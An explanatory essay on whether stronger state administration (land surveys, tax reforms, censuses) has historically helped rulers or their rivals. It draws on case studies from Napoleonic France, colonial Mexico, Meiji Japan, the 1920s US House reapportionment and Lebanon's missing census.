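# Did earlier gains in state administrative capacity favour incumbents or challengers?

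## What administrative capacity is and how it can help rulers or their rivals

Administrative capacity is a state's ability to gather information, keep records and carry out decisions through its civil offices. A government with high capacity knows roughly who lives in the country, who owns which land and who has a right to a pension, and it can act on that knowledge in remote districts as well as in the capital. States built this ability piecemeal over several centuries, with censuses, land surveys, tax offices and identity cards, and more recently with databases and fingerprint checks.

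Scholars disagree about who gains politically when administrative capacity grows. Some hold that better administration keeps rulers in power. Others point out that it has also given subjects, auditors and opposition parties new ways to resist rulers. The same question now arises for governments that hand parts of their paperwork to AI.

### The main terms, and a village before and after a survey

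Political scientists usually treat administration as one part of "state capacity", which also includes coercion and taxation. Hanson (2018), in *State Capacity and the Resilience of Electoral Authoritarianism*, defines state capacity as the ability of state institutions to carry out official goals, and divides it into extractive, coercive and administrative capacity. These depend on one another: a tax office needs records and, in the last resort, police, who themselves need wages and files. Hanson also warns against equating an effective administration with an honest one, because a hierarchy that runs on bribes can still carry out orders from the top.

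Much of this literature draws on the sociologist Michael Mann. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, separated two things that people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's leaders can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across its territory. A Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power in principle and little infrastructural power, so a subject at a safe distance was hard to get at. Leaders of modern democracies answer to voters and courts, yet their governments tax wages at source and hold large stores of information about everyone. Mann crossed the two dimensions to get four types of state:

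| | Short administrative reach | Long administrative reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders must negotiate** | Feudal (medieval European kingdoms) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **Leaders can act alone** | Imperial (ancient Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (tendencies in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union) |

Because the dimensions are independent, greater infrastructural power does not determine who directs the state. In Mann's account, a state with great infrastructural power may still be only an instrument of forces outside the state.

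The third term, legibility, comes from the political scientist James Scott and means the extent to which distant officials can learn about people, land and transactions from standardised records. *Seeing Like a State* gives the example of a village that has never been surveyed. Everyone there knows who holds the meadow by the river, what its fodder is worth and which feudal dues go with it. An official in the capital knows none of this, so the treasury taxes the village as a whole and relies on local officials to report the village's size. Those officials have an incentive to undercount the inhabitants, understate the acreage and exaggerate storm damage.

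Then surveyors arrive, measure each parcel and enter it in a cadastre, an official register of land that records location, owner and usually taxable value. Officials in the capital now know much of what the neighbours already knew, so a clerk who has never seen the meadow can send its holder a tax bill.

A register can also misrepresent how land is farmed. Scott describes Russian villages where each household farmed as many as ten or fifteen scattered strips. Before the First World War, reformers tried to replace these with single farms that could be mapped, but some farmers consolidated only on paper and kept ploughing their old strips. When the tsarist government requisitioned grain and animals during the war, it still did not know how much it could reasonably take, and it ruined some farmers while others hoarded.

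### Which office-holder, and which rival

An incumbent is whoever holds office, but the survey in Scott's village helped one office-holder at the expense of another. So it matters whether the incumbent is a national ruler (a monarch, a president, a ruling party), a local office-holder such as a mayor or village head, or a programme official who runs a payroll or hands out subsidised grain. In eighteenth-century Europe, the local nobility and clergy collected their own dues and tithes and had exemptions from royal tax. Scott notes that they were bound to see any general survey as a threat to this income and their exemptions.

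New records can also unintentionally give power to the people who understand them. In the Mekong Delta under French rule, most cultivators could not read the paperwork for land titles, but Vietnamese secretaries and interpreters understood it, and some of them became landlords of whole villages.

A challenger may be an opposition party, a rival elite, a protest movement or a rebel group. National rulers have most to fear from rivals close to them. Hanson cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that far more dictators lose power through coups and assassinations than through popular uprisings or transitions to democracy. A list of residents probably helps a ruler more in finding rebels than in stopping a coup by a general the ruler sees every week. Oversight bodies (courts, auditors, election authorities, legislatures and the press) can check incumbents without seeking office themselves.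 Whether administrative capacity helps them usually depends on whether they can see the state's records.

### The argument that capacity entrenches rulers

Slater and Fenner (2011), in *State Power and Staying Power*, argue that the state is the most powerful weapon an authoritarian regime has. They challenge research that attributes the survival of autocracies to parties, elections and parliaments. They identify four "infrastructural mechanisms" through which a regime uses the state: coercing rivals, extracting revenue, registering citizens and cultivating dependence. The incumbent in their account is always the national ruler.

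Coercion depends on administration too, though less obviously than the other three. Hanson reasons that force is likely to work best when backed by intelligence gathering and careful planning. A government that knows organisers' names and addresses can arrest a few of them without having to intimidate a whole town. It also needs revenue to pay soldiers and police. Hanson reads earlier research as showing that autocracies that hold multiparty elections on an unfair footing are vulnerable to collapse when they cannot pay their security forces properly.

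Registration supports the other mechanisms because taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion each begin with a list of names. Scott came to the idea of legibility by asking why states had always tried to settle nomads and other people who move around, and concluded that rulers wanted to simplify these three tasks.

People's dependence on the state also gives rulers a less visible means of control. Mann observed that the modern state directly provides most people's subsistence through public jobs, pensions and family allowances. A household that lives on such payments takes a risk when it opposes whoever controls them. A ruler who decides who gets credit and business licences can similarly punish opponents higher up the social scale without arresting anyone.

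In Scott's account, standard titles and measures also shifted power from localities to national rulers. Serious resistance to kings used to start in those localities. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, in *European revolutions, 1492–1992*, found many revolts of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries in which whole communities followed a great lord, their patron, against royal authority. Such alliances faded in the eighteenth century, as rulers learned to govern without the lords.

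Better records may also make revolt a less effective way for subjects to win tax relief. *No taxation without administration* models a Crown that faces no institutional limits but does not know how wealthy its subjects are. In the model, a tax revolt, even a hopeless one, is credible evidence that the burden is too heavy, and the Crown may grant relief after crushing it. A ruler who can read wealth from a register would seem to have less to learn from a revolt, and so less reason to grant relief after one, though this inference goes beyond the model's results.

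The entrenchment argument is weakened by the fact that a disciplined ruling party can also watch rivals and distribute favours. Hanson distinguishes the regime (the rules about who holds power) from the state it controls. Hanson classes South Korea from 1963 to 1987 as a capable state under a weak regime, and Indonesia from 1965 to 1998 as a low-capacity state under a strong regime. The Indonesian regime lasted more than thirty years, so long rule is poor evidence of good administration.

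### The argument that capacity arms their rivals

Tilly drew on the same European history and saw that subjects gained too. Before about 1750, most rulers governed indirectly, through landlords, churchmen, merchants and city councils with wide autonomy. The cost of large standing armies then pushed rulers to govern directly, by taxing, conscripting and registering people household by household. This brought rulers more men and money, but it also meant that people in different provinces now dealt with the same national government. Peasants who had once quarrelled with their own lords now shared a grievance against that government with peasants in every other province.

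Rulers who needed that much from the population had to bargain for it. In Tilly's account, residents took on heavier obligations to the state and gained rights of redress, voice and compensation in the process. Under the pressure of war taxes and conscription, political organisers turned the old and rather conservative idea of ancient popular rights into a doctrine of popular sovereignty. Tilly's earlier essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, traces courts and representative assemblies to the same source, since people under the state's protection could use them to demand the protection they were due. Boucoyannis calls the fiscal part of this reasoning the "bargaining model of representation", in which rulers who need taxes obtain them by conceding a say in government.

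Tilly's best evidence is the change in how people protested. Eighteenth-century English workers knew how to punish someone who broke a strike, but they had hardly any means of acting directly against a Member of Parliament they disliked. Nineteenth-century workers held public meetings, demonstrations and petition drives, which they could use for different issues and in different towns, and so on a national scale. In Britain, the war years from 1792 to 1815 brought steep rises in taxation and in the size of the armed forces. They also strengthened Parliament, and popular campaigns increasingly addressed their demands to it. Even policing could help challengers as well as restrain them. By setting legal limits on street demonstrations, French legislators helped to make the demonstration a permanent part of politics.

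There are two reasons for caution. First, capitalism, urban growth and war were transforming Europe in the same decades, and Tilly himself credits the growth of states and of capitalism jointly. Second, he says that people need common interests, shared organisation, resources and some security against repression before they make collective demands. Direct taxation gives them a common interest but does not guarantee the rest, and a state that registers everyone may be well placed to deny them that security.

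Another argument that administrative capacity helps challengers is that records can inform anyone who obtains them. Scott stresses that a cadastral map exists for outsiders. In 1607 the English surveyor John Norden sold maps to aristocrats on the promise that a lord could inspect his manor from his chair. A map offers the same benefit to a tax inspector and to any judge, auditor or journalist who can get hold of it. When every village reports in the same units, a village whose taxable acreage has halved without explanation stands out. The first to lose are local office-holders and programme officials, whose word used to be the only source. A national ruler loses only if someone outside the ruler's control can read the files and publish what is in them.

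Records can also protect people against the national government. Broadstreet's *State capacity*, an overview on a blog about historical political economy, describes Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer's research on Colombia. The coverage of municipal land registers there grew very quickly just when conservative elites feared land reform and expropriation. Landowners accepted a greater risk of taxation because a registered title was harder to take away.

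The two arguments can conflict when applied to elections. Merete Seeberg holds that a ruler needs administrative capacity to rig a vote, since someone has to organise the manipulation centrally and carry it out locally. Jessica Fortin-Rittberger expects capacity to reduce fraud, because capable and independent agencies enforce electoral law. Hanson reconciles them by pointing out that they have different kinds of administration in mind. Seeberg's has reach and competence but need not be professional or impartial, while Fortin-Rittberger's is a rule-bound bureaucracy that politicians find hard to penetrate. If Hanson is right, how a better voter database affects a ruling party's prospects depends heavily on who employs the people who run it.

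### When state and society grow together

*The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, popularised the view that liberty needs both a state strong enough to keep order and a society strong enough to restrain it. MIT News describes the process as a race between state and society, which the book calls the "Red Queen effect" after the scene in *Through the Looking-Glass*. If the race stays balanced, a country remains in the corridor where free societies can exist. A Cato Institute review explains that as the state takes on new tasks, society's power must also grow just to keep the state under control.

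Acemoglu and Robinson (2023), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, formalised this idea as a contest for power between civil society and an elite, defined as those who control the state. The elite invests in state capacity, and society invests in its own ability to organise. Both investments help the side that makes them compete for power, but they also benefit everyone through public services and coordination. The winner sets policy, and the two sides' relative strength does not fully determine who wins. Capacity takes more investment to build below a certain threshold than above it, because a first tax service needs trained, paid and supervised staff all over the country before it collects much. A side that starts far behind therefore has little reason to catch up.

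There are three possible long-run outcomes, depending on how strong the elite and society are relative to each other at the start. If the elite is far stronger, a despotic state emerges, as in early modern Prussia. If society is far stronger, the state stays weak, as in Montenegro. If the two are closely matched, each keeps investing because the other does, which produces what Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state, such as Switzerland. Inclusive states end up with more state capacity than despotic ones, because an elite that has already won has less incentive to keep building it. Mann had similarly observed that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, despite their despotic power, mobilised their societies less fully in the Second World War than Britain did.

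An event that strengthens the state can move a weak state into the corridor, but the same event can push a balanced state out of it into despotism. If two countries have equally organised societies, the one whose state is already stronger is at greater risk of being pushed into despotism. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore reject the advice to build a strong state first and democracy later, which they associate with Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama.

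The model treats everyone who controls the state as a single player, so it cannot represent a reform that strengthens one powerholder against another. In Scott's village, the king and the local noble both held public power but wanted opposite things from the survey. The three historical cases also illustrate the mechanism but do not test it.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing how long rulers last in countries with high and low administrative capacity might not settle the dispute. If the conditional view is right, the average would combine countries where capacity helped the ruler with countries where it helped the opposition, and might show no effect.

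Administrative capacity may be a result of secure rule rather than its cause. A land survey takes years to pay for itself, so a president who expects to be in office for decades has more reason to order one than a president who fears a coup within months. Historical forces can also produce both capacity and secure rule. Slater and Fenner trace state power to long-term forces of this kind, which may also have shaped the opposition.

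The surviving evidence is also lopsided. A register that landlords blocked, or that clerks filled with invented figures, seldom leaves a clean data series, so failures tend to go unstudied. Where records exist, researchers mostly have to infer capacity from its results. Tax revenue is the usual measure, but it would miss much of what happened in Colombia, where landowners wanted the registers for their own protection. Income per head rises with capacity but, as Hanson warns, often directly affects the outcome under study. A census can show how well a state collects basic facts, but enumerators' politics can affect its accuracy. The Broadstreet overview reports that in the American South after the Civil War, enumerators recorded white residents' ages less accurately in counties with larger Black populations.

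Support for a ruler is also hard to measure. *The political costs of taxation*, a study of the salt tax in early modern France, notes that no simple measure exists without regular elections, and that many factors affect support, which makes the effect of taxation hard to isolate.

Researchers have three main methods for dealing with these problems. One, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in places that received a system with the change in places that did not. It assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the system. Data from earlier years can make this assumption more or less believable but cannot prove it.

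Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off that decides which ones are treated, such as towns with populations slightly above or below a legal threshold. Towns this close to the cut-off should be alike in other respects, so a jump in outcomes there suggests that the treatment caused it, though only for towns of about that size.

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which places or people receive the system and which serve as the comparison. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a large later difference between them is strong evidence that the system had an effect.

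All three designs need many comparable units. A country has hundreds of mayors and thousands of payroll clerks but only one national ruler at a time, so these designs can provide much more evidence about how a new system affects local office-holders and programme officials than about whether it keeps a president in power.

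## Land surveys in Napoleonic France, colonial Mexico and Meiji Japan

### From a field to a tax bill

A government can tax land without knowing much about it. In the 1790s the French treasury fixed a total for the land tax, and officials divided it among the departments and smaller districts. In each commune, the lowest unit of local government, local authorities then divided the commune's share among their neighbours. Napoleon's finance minister, Martin Gaudin, complained that family ties, friendships and hostility to the rich or the absent influenced this last stage. *The Limits of Informational Capacity* (Degrave 2024) cites an official report of 1817 in which some taxpayers paid as little as 2.4 per cent of their income from land, while others paid 50 per cent.

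A cadastral survey replaces this bargaining with a calculation. Surveyors measure the plots, clerks name an owner for each plot, valuers estimate its value, and the tax office multiplies that value by a tax rate.

In Napoleonic France, the prefect (the government's appointee in each department) chose one or two cantons (groups of about a dozen communes) to survey each year. Surveyors settled the boundaries between communes, then mapped every plot, treating one farmer's vineyard and wheat field as separate plots. An outside expert sorted the land under each crop into up to five classes of quality and used local rents and food prices to set a price for each class. Finally, a tax inspector adjusted the values to make them comparable across communes.

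Most of the disputes concern valuation. Anyone with a measuring chain can check an area, but the value of a vineyard is partly a matter of opinion. The French instructions on valuation ran to more than a hundred pages. They barred the expert from owning property in the canton and gave mayors only a consultative role. The local authorities who used to share out the tax thus lost their discretion and could no longer protect the owners they had favoured. Neighbours who had been paying too much stood to gain. A survey also tends to hurt people whose rights do not fit the form, such as villagers who graze animals on common land, because the clerk has to write down an owner.

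### A French survey that raised little money

Napoleon's government began its parcel-by-parcel cadastre in 1807 and had surveyed about a third of France when the regime fell in 1814. The royalists who came to power with the restored Bourbon monarchy disliked the cadastre because they saw it as too centralised and as legal confirmation of the Revolution's land confiscations. Communes whose taxes had risen because of the survey complained, and the government cancelled the increases.

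A law of 1821 then made the survey optional, passed the cost to the departments and left valuation to local landowners. The survey no longer aimed to make communes comparable, so it could now shift tax only between neighbours within a commune. Surveyors finished the work in the mid-1840s.

Degrave used digitised maps to date the survey in 2,697 cantons, 93 per cent of the total, and ran two main comparisons. The first, a difference-in-differences analysis, tested whether the state grew stronger in a department as surveyors covered more of it. Land-tax receipts did not rise and, if anything, fell. The state did not replace locally born tax collectors with outsiders, and it spent as much as before on the soldiers it billeted on late payers. Attacks on gendarmes, the rural police, showed no clear change either. The tax figures exist only for whole departments, so they could hide gains in particular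 cantons, but the fall in receipts suggests any such gains were small.

For the second, long-run comparison, Degrave took neighbouring communes on either side of a canton boundary, where one side had the centralised survey and the other had the later, landowner-led version. In 1881 direct-tax receipts per head were about 3.5 per cent higher on the centralised side. This is a regression discontinuity, which ideally requires the communes on both sides of the boundary to be otherwise similar. The centrally surveyed communes, however, were closer to administrative capitals, had more people and stood on less rugged ground. Degrave adjusted for these differences but could not rule out others. Since both sides had a survey by then, the result partly reflects who ran it, and it cannot show what would have happened without one.

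The survey may never have been meant to raise more money. Officials insisted from the start that its main purpose was fairness, but they had an obvious reason to tell landowners so. Better evidence is that governments later turned to indirect taxes, mostly on goods, whose share of ordinary revenue rose from 20 per cent to around 60 per cent from the 1820s. Degrave concludes that landowners tolerated the cadastre on condition that the land tax stayed low and fixed. There was also a political reason to leave the land tax alone. Until 1848 only men who paid a lot of tax could vote, so changing it would have changed the electorate.

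The maps were useful for other things. Five years after a centralised survey, a canton was 3.6 per cent more likely to have a public works project approved. Communes also became more likely to rent out or sell their common land, though these data cover only about a third of departments. The rentals and sales probably hurt villagers who had used the land freely.

These findings support part of Scott's account. The men who planned the survey had the aims Scott attributes to states, and the maps did help to turn commons into standard property. But Scott also treats the cadastral map as central to the modern state's power, and France had such a map for decades without collecting more land tax. *Cadasters and Economic Growth* (D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson, 2023) likewise found no effect of cadastres on property or direct taxes across countries. It seems that making land legible allowed French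 governments to tax it more, but that landowners had enough influence to stop them.

There is little evidence that the survey protected national rulers. France changed regime in 1814, 1815, 1830 and 1848. Degrave did not test whether the survey affected these changes, and each regime fell for reasons that had little to do with it. The survey had threatened the position of local landowners in 1807, but after 1821 they were valuing land themselves.

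### A Mexican reform that raised money and made enemies

In 1776 the Spanish Crown took over the collection of the *alcabala*, a sales tax, throughout colonial Mexico. The reform involved no land survey, but it too took tax collection away from local powerholders, and this time the ruler collected more. Until then, royal agents had collected the tax in some districts. In others, the Crown had sold the right to collect it to merchants (tax farming) or granted it by charter to city councils and merchant groups. The new administration cancelled contracts that still had years to run, ended exemptions, and assessed goods at market prices instead of accepting a figure that taxpayers swore to.

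Garfias and Sellars (2019), in *When State Building Backfires*, compared revenue in 87 districts before and after the change. The typical district's revenue roughly doubled between 1775 and 1778. But it rose about as much in districts that royal agents already ran, so stricter rules or growing trade may explain the increase better than the removal of the contractors does.

The political scientists Garfias and Sellars argue that collecting this revenue made rebellion against the Crown more likely a generation later. In 1810 the priest Miguel Hidalgo led tens of thousands of peasants in a revolt that began the Mexican War of Independence. Garfias and Sellars recorded which districts had insurgent activity between 1810 and 1821. Districts where local elites had lost the right to collect the tax were 24 to 28 percentage points more likely to have it than districts where the Crown had always collected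 directly. This is a large gap, given that just over half of the districts in the comparison had any insurgent activity.

Their explanation is that the Crown relied on provincial elites to finance and organise the militias that kept order, and an elite that has lost its tax income has less reason to pay for putting down a revolt. Rebellion then looks less dangerous to peasants who think the local elite will stand aside, even if they care nothing about tax contracts. Each elite also has to guess what the others will do, because a government that falls cannot punish those who deserted it. In the model, a bad harvest is therefore most dangerous to a ruler when local elites are resentful and the central government looks weak.

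In 1808, Napoleon invaded Spain and deposed its king while drought destroyed the Mexican maize crop. A famine in 1785–86 had killed more than 80,000 people without causing a revolt comparable to the insurgency that followed 1808. Garfias and Sellars measured drought from tree rings and found that fighting during the insurgency was 14 to 21 percentage points more likely in districts where the 1808 drought was one standard deviation more severe.

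The estimate for the tax reform is still a correlation. Merchants bid for the right to tax districts that looked profitable, and profitable districts may have rebelled for other reasons. The gap is 25 points after allowing for earlier tax revenue, but revenue data exist for only 83 districts and the result is less certain. The data show where people fought, not whether elites held back their militias. The historian John Tutino, whom Garfias and Sellars quote, concluded that colonial elites were not divided when the revolt came. Royal forces crushed Hidalgo within a year. Garfias and Sellars reply that the rebels misjudged how much support they had. If so, the reform made the Crown more likely to face a revolt but perhaps no more likely to lose one. Independence came later, through a coalition of conservative elites.

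The Crown seems to have understood the danger. It let mine owners form a Mining Tribunal to defend their interests, but offered nothing similar to the merchants and councils that lost the sales tax. Centralisation did not always backfire. Garfias and Sellars (2025), in *Fiscal Legibility and State Development*, found that when a technical change made local economic activity in colonial Mexico easier to observe, the Crown took more direct control of taxation and invested further in information.

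### The Japanese land tax of 1873

Japan's government tried to survey the country's land and take power from local rulers at the same time. Until 1868 the Tokugawa shoguns, who were hereditary military rulers, governed Japan but left much of it to some 260 feudal lords. Each lord taxed the harvest in his own domain, mostly in rice. Steele, Paik and Tanaka, in *Constraining the Samurai*, report that the lord's share ranged from 15 to 70 per cent of the rice yield.

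The men who overthrew the shogun were mostly lower-ranking samurai, the hereditary warrior class. They ruled in the name of the Meiji emperor, and historians usually call them the Meiji oligarchy. In 1871 they abolished the domains. According to Niwa's *The Reform of the Land Tax and the Government Programme*, their finance ministry next planned to survey the whole country, issue a certificate for every piece of land, legalise land sales and tax land at a fixed rate on its value.

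The law followed in July 1873. The owner now owed 3 per cent of the land's value each year, in money. The sum was to stay the same in good harvests and bad, as the translation in Japan Society's *Land Tax Reform Law of 1873* shows. The law also offered a gradual reduction to 1 per cent once new taxes on goods brought in enough.

Few plots had a market price, because the old regime had banned land sales. Officials therefore worked out a value from the harvest. Ike (1947), in *Taxation and Landownership in the Westernization of Japan*, reproduces the finance ministry's model calculation for one *tanbu* of rice land, about a quarter of an acre:

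| Step | Yen |
|---|---|
| Harvest: 1.6 *koku* of rice (about 8 bushels) at 3 yen | 4.80 |
| Less seed and fertiliser, 15 per cent of the harvest | −0.72 |
| Less national land tax, 3 per cent of land value | −1.224 |
| Less local tax, 1 per cent of land value | −0.408 |
| Net profit | 2.448 |
| Land value: net profit divided by 6 per cent | 40.80 |

The tax and the land value depended on each other, so officials had to solve for both together. With V as the value, 0.06V = 4.08 − 0.04V, which gives V = 40.80. The owner owed 1.224 yen in national tax, about a quarter of the harvest. Local tax raised the total to 34 per cent. The formula deducted nothing for the farmer's labour, and according to Ike, seed and fertiliser usually cost more than the 15 per cent it deducted for them.

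Farmers were supposed to propose land values themselves and negotiate if officials thought the values too low. In one county in Aichi prefecture, an official wrote the figures himself. When village headmen refused to sign them, he called the headmen traitors and produced a rope to frighten them. Forty-three villages later revolted against him. Peasant risings broke out in many places between 1873 and 1878, including large ones in Ise and Makabe in 1876. In January 1877 the government cut the tax rate to 2.5 per cent. The owner of the model plot now owed 1.02 yen, about 0.20 yen less than before.

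Ike credits the peasant revolts with forcing this cut and several smaller concessions, such as the right to pay part of the tax in rice. But the government also faced a threat from the samurai. In 1876 it had replaced their hereditary stipends with bonds, despite their resistance, and in 1877 it faced a major samurai rebellion in Satsuma, in the south. The government may have wanted to keep angry farmers from joining the samurai.

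Inflation then helped landowners much more than the tax cut had. Rice sold for 10.20 yen per *koku* in 1880. At that price the model plot's harvest was worth 16.32 yen, and the unchanged tax of 1.02 yen was about 6 per cent of that. Tenant farmers gained little because they paid their rent in rice. Using average prices for 1878 to 1887, Ike reports that the state received 11.5 per cent of the proceeds from rented land, the tenant 32 per cent and the landlord 56.5 per cent.

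The certificates had already strengthened landlords. Some peasants had mortgaged land but kept a permanent right to farm it, and others had earned a similar right by clearing wasteland with a merchant's money. Officials gave the certificates for this land to the moneylender or the merchant. Many villages also let the government take their common forests and meadows to avoid paying tax on them.

### Did the survey create the demand for a parliament?

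If the bargaining argument is right, landowners who pay a new national tax will demand a say in how the government spends it. Some of the Japanese evidence fits this prediction. In January 1874 Itagaki Taisuke and several other former members of the government petitioned for an elected assembly, arguing that taxpayers have a right to share in government. Prosperous farmers and village landowners joined the movement in large numbers late in the decade. In 1880 peasants from seven counties declared in a manifesto that farm taxes as high as theirs were rare in other countries.

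Unequal treatment gave the movement another grievance. According to *The Revision of the Land Tax System*, Yamaguchi prefecture, the home of several leading oligarchs, had lowered its land tax on its own initiative. In the later 1880s critics cited this when they accused the government of partisanship and called for a national reduction. Before the reform, farmers could hardly have made such a comparison, because each lord had his own tax system.

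But the timing fits poorly with the claim that the survey caused the demand. Itagaki's petition came only six months after the land-tax law, when officials had barely started to value the country's land, and the former samurai who wrote it had just resigned from the government in a dispute over Korea. The movement gathered strength around 1880, when high rice prices had made the tax lighter than at any time since the reform. If the tax burden alone had driven the movement, it should have peaked before 1877.

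Several other explanations fit at least as well. Samurai had lost their stipends and their monopoly on military service, and those outside the ruling group had few other routes back to power. Foreign examples were also well known. Gale's *Japan Institutes Land Reforms, 150 Years Ago* describes the Iwakura mission of 1871–73, whose senior officials spent months studying the political and economic systems of the United States and Britain. Peasants had also revolted against taxes long before the survey, and those revolts had never led to a parliament.

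Most plausibly, former samurai started the movement for their own reasons and the land tax later gave them allies. Landowners throughout the country paid the same tax and could complain about it to the same government, and inflation gave them the money and leisure to organise. This is close to Tilly's view that a shared grievance needs resources and organisation before it becomes a collective demand. A better test would compare petitions from districts surveyed early with those from districts surveyed late, much as Degrave did for France.

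The tax records had a clearer effect on who could take part. When the government created prefectural assemblies in 1878, it gave the vote to men who paid at least 5 yen in land tax. For the national parliament, the 1889 election law required 15 yen in direct national taxes, which limited the electorate to about 1 per cent of the population. At a rate of 2.5 per cent, a farmer needed land worth 600 yen to qualify. Using the land values in the ministry's model calculation, that is about 3.6 acres, while an 1874 survey found that the average family farmed about 2.4. The land survey had made landowners taxable, and its records now qualified the richer ones to vote and left out tenants altogether. As in France, those voters also faced an awkward choice, because a further tax cut would have disqualified some of them unless parliament lowered the threshold too.

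### What the oligarchy gained

At the top of society, the feudal lords lost most from the reform, which helped to abolish their land tenure. Unlike the Mexican tax contractors, they and their retainers received compensation, in the form of bonds. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, stresses that Meiji leaders gave old elites roles in the new order, which may help to explain why such drastic centralisation did not bring the government down. The Satsuma Rebellion showed that the bonds did not satisfy everyone, but the new conscript army was strong enough to defeat the rebels.

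The oligarchs also gained predictable revenue. The land tax supplied 82 per cent of ordinary government revenue between 1868 and 1875, though the new system was not fully in place for most of that period. Once it was, farmers bore the risk of a bad harvest or a fall in prices. From 1881, the finance minister, Matsukata Masayoshi, withdrew paper money from circulation to end inflation. Rice prices fell by about 40 per cent between 1882 and 1884, while the tax stayed the same. Ike counts 367,744 owners who lost land for unpaid taxes between 1883 and 1890, and who owed an average of 0.31 yen. In 1884, with no national parliament to stop it, the government dropped its promise to lower the tax rate to 1 per cent.

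In Japan's first parliamentary election, in July 1890, parties opposed to the oligarchy won a majority in the lower house with the votes of landowners whom the oligarchs had registered in order to tax. The opposition made lower land taxes one of its main demands and forced the government to accept cuts in the first budget.

The oligarchs, however, had prepared for this in the constitution of 1889. Cabinets did not need a majority in parliament, and if parliament rejected a budget, the government could reuse the previous year's. Existing taxes stayed in force until a new law changed them, and such a law needed the consent of an upper house full of nobles and imperial appointees. The opposition could therefore block new taxes, but it could not stop the government from collecting the land tax.

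## Censuses and population registers

Japan's land-tax records determined who could vote. A census more often determines a region's share of parliamentary seats and public money, which many countries divide by population. A politician can therefore lose a seat after a new census even if no one votes differently.

Our World in Data's *Census based on population register recently completed* (2023) defines a modern census as one that counts everyone in a well-defined territory individually and at one moment. A population register is a continuously updated record of every person. Politicians who fight over a census usually care about the totals. A register is both useful and dangerous because it connects names to addresses.

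### How a new count moves a seat

Suppose a country has 11 seats and two regions, the Plain and the Highlands. At the old count there was one seat for every 100,000 people. The Plain's population then grows while the Highlands' stays the same, so there is now one seat for every 120,000 people.

| | Old count | Seats | New count | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlands | 600,000 | 6 | 600,000 | 5 |
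| Plain | 500,000 | 5 | 720,000 | 6 |

The Highlands have lost no residents, but they lose a seat and their majority in parliament. (Real populations never divide this neatly, so countries also need a rounding rule, and the last seat can depend on it.)

Parliament could add two seats, so that the Highlands kept their six and the Plain had seven. No Highland member would then have to lose a seat, though the region would still lose its majority. Parliament could also keep using the old count. Highland members can decide which to do, because they hold six of the 11 seats when the new figures arrive.

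### The United States after 1920

For more than a century, the US Congress usually added seats to the House of Representatives, which grew from 105 members after the 1790 census to 435 after the 1910 census. Napolio and Jenkins (2023), in *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment*, report that another 60 seats would have been needed after the 1920 census to keep any state from losing one. The chamber was already so full that members had given up their individual desks. If the House stayed at 435, eleven states, including Iowa, Kansas, Mississippi and Vermont, would each lose at least one seat. The 1920 census was also the first to find that more Americans lived in towns and cities than in the countryside.

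Congress argued about reapportionment for the rest of the decade and never applied the 1920 census figures. In January 1921 the House voted to stay at 435 seats rather than grow to 483, but the Senate let the bill die. In October the House sent a bill for 460 seats back to committee by 172 votes to 168. Another bill for 435 seats failed in 1927. Some opponents said the census was inaccurate.

The incumbents who expected to lose were members of Congress from the eleven states due to lose seats. Napolio and Jenkins compared their votes with those of members from states due to gain seats, allowing for party, ideology and how urban each district was. Members from the losing states were 68 percentage points less likely to vote for keeping the House at 435 seats in January 1921, and 64 points less likely to vote for the law that passed in 1929. But they were also 68 points less likely to vote to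 send the 460-seat bill back to committee, so they seem to have objected to losing seats more than to using the new census.

Some city-dwellers at the time suspected rural politicians of protecting Prohibition and the limits on immigration, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Reapportionment Then and Now*. One Maine Republican warned the House that large cities were coming to control Congress. But Napolio and Jenkins found that members from rural districts were no more opposed to reapportionment than others, after accounting for party and the state's expected loss of seats. Since many of the losing states were rural, the wish to protect rural interests is hard to separate completely from the wish to keep seats.

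Apportionment based on the old figures became steadily more unfair. One Michigan district had 1.35 million residents, according to Campaigns & Elections, while ten of Missouri's sixteen districts had fewer than 180,000 each. Napolio and Jenkins calculate that 15 per cent of the House's recorded votes in the 1920s had margins smaller than the number of seats that should have moved between states. Few of those results would necessarily have changed, because the new members would not all have voted the other way.

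The law of 1929 fixed the House at 435 seats and required the Department of Commerce to divide them among the states by a formula after each census, starting in 1930. Members could no longer block reapportionment by failing to agree. But to win votes, the bill's sponsor removed a requirement that states draw compact districts of nearly equal population. State legislatures could then keep rural districts less populous than urban ones, and many did until the Supreme Court stopped them in the 1960s.

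Napolio and Jenkins think this concession won over members who trusted their state legislature to draw them a safe district. Republicans from states with a Republican legislature were indeed 23 points more likely to back the final bill than those from states with a Democratic one. But Republicans from states where each party controlled one chamber were 47 points more likely to back it than that same group, and it is not obvious why they would have felt safest.

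### Lebanon and Bolivia

Lebanon's leaders have avoided such disputes by not holding a census. The last one, in 1932 under French rule, found a narrow Christian majority among residents. Rania Maktabi showed in *The Lebanese Census of 1932 Revisited* (1999) that officials also counted many emigrants, most of them Christian, so the size of the majority depended on whom officials treated as Lebanese. Politicians later used the census to justify a division of power in which the president is always a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Parliament had six Christian members for every five Muslims until 1989, when the agreement that ended the civil war gave each group half the seats.

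Most estimates now put Christians at about a third of Lebanon's citizens, so Christian leaders have the most to lose from an accurate count. Sunni and Shia leaders also take a risk, since a census would show which of their communities is larger. Many Lebanese also fear that publishing the figures would restart old conflicts, and a leader could oppose a census for that reason alone.

Lebanese law fixes each religious community's share of seats, so a census would not change the division by itself. Politicians would also learn little from one, because the electoral roll records every voter's religious community and party organisers can add up the totals. But Lebanon lacks an official figure that a challenger could use to demand a different division. The absence of a census there is at least partly a choice, although researchers often treat a missing census as a sign of weak administrative capacity.

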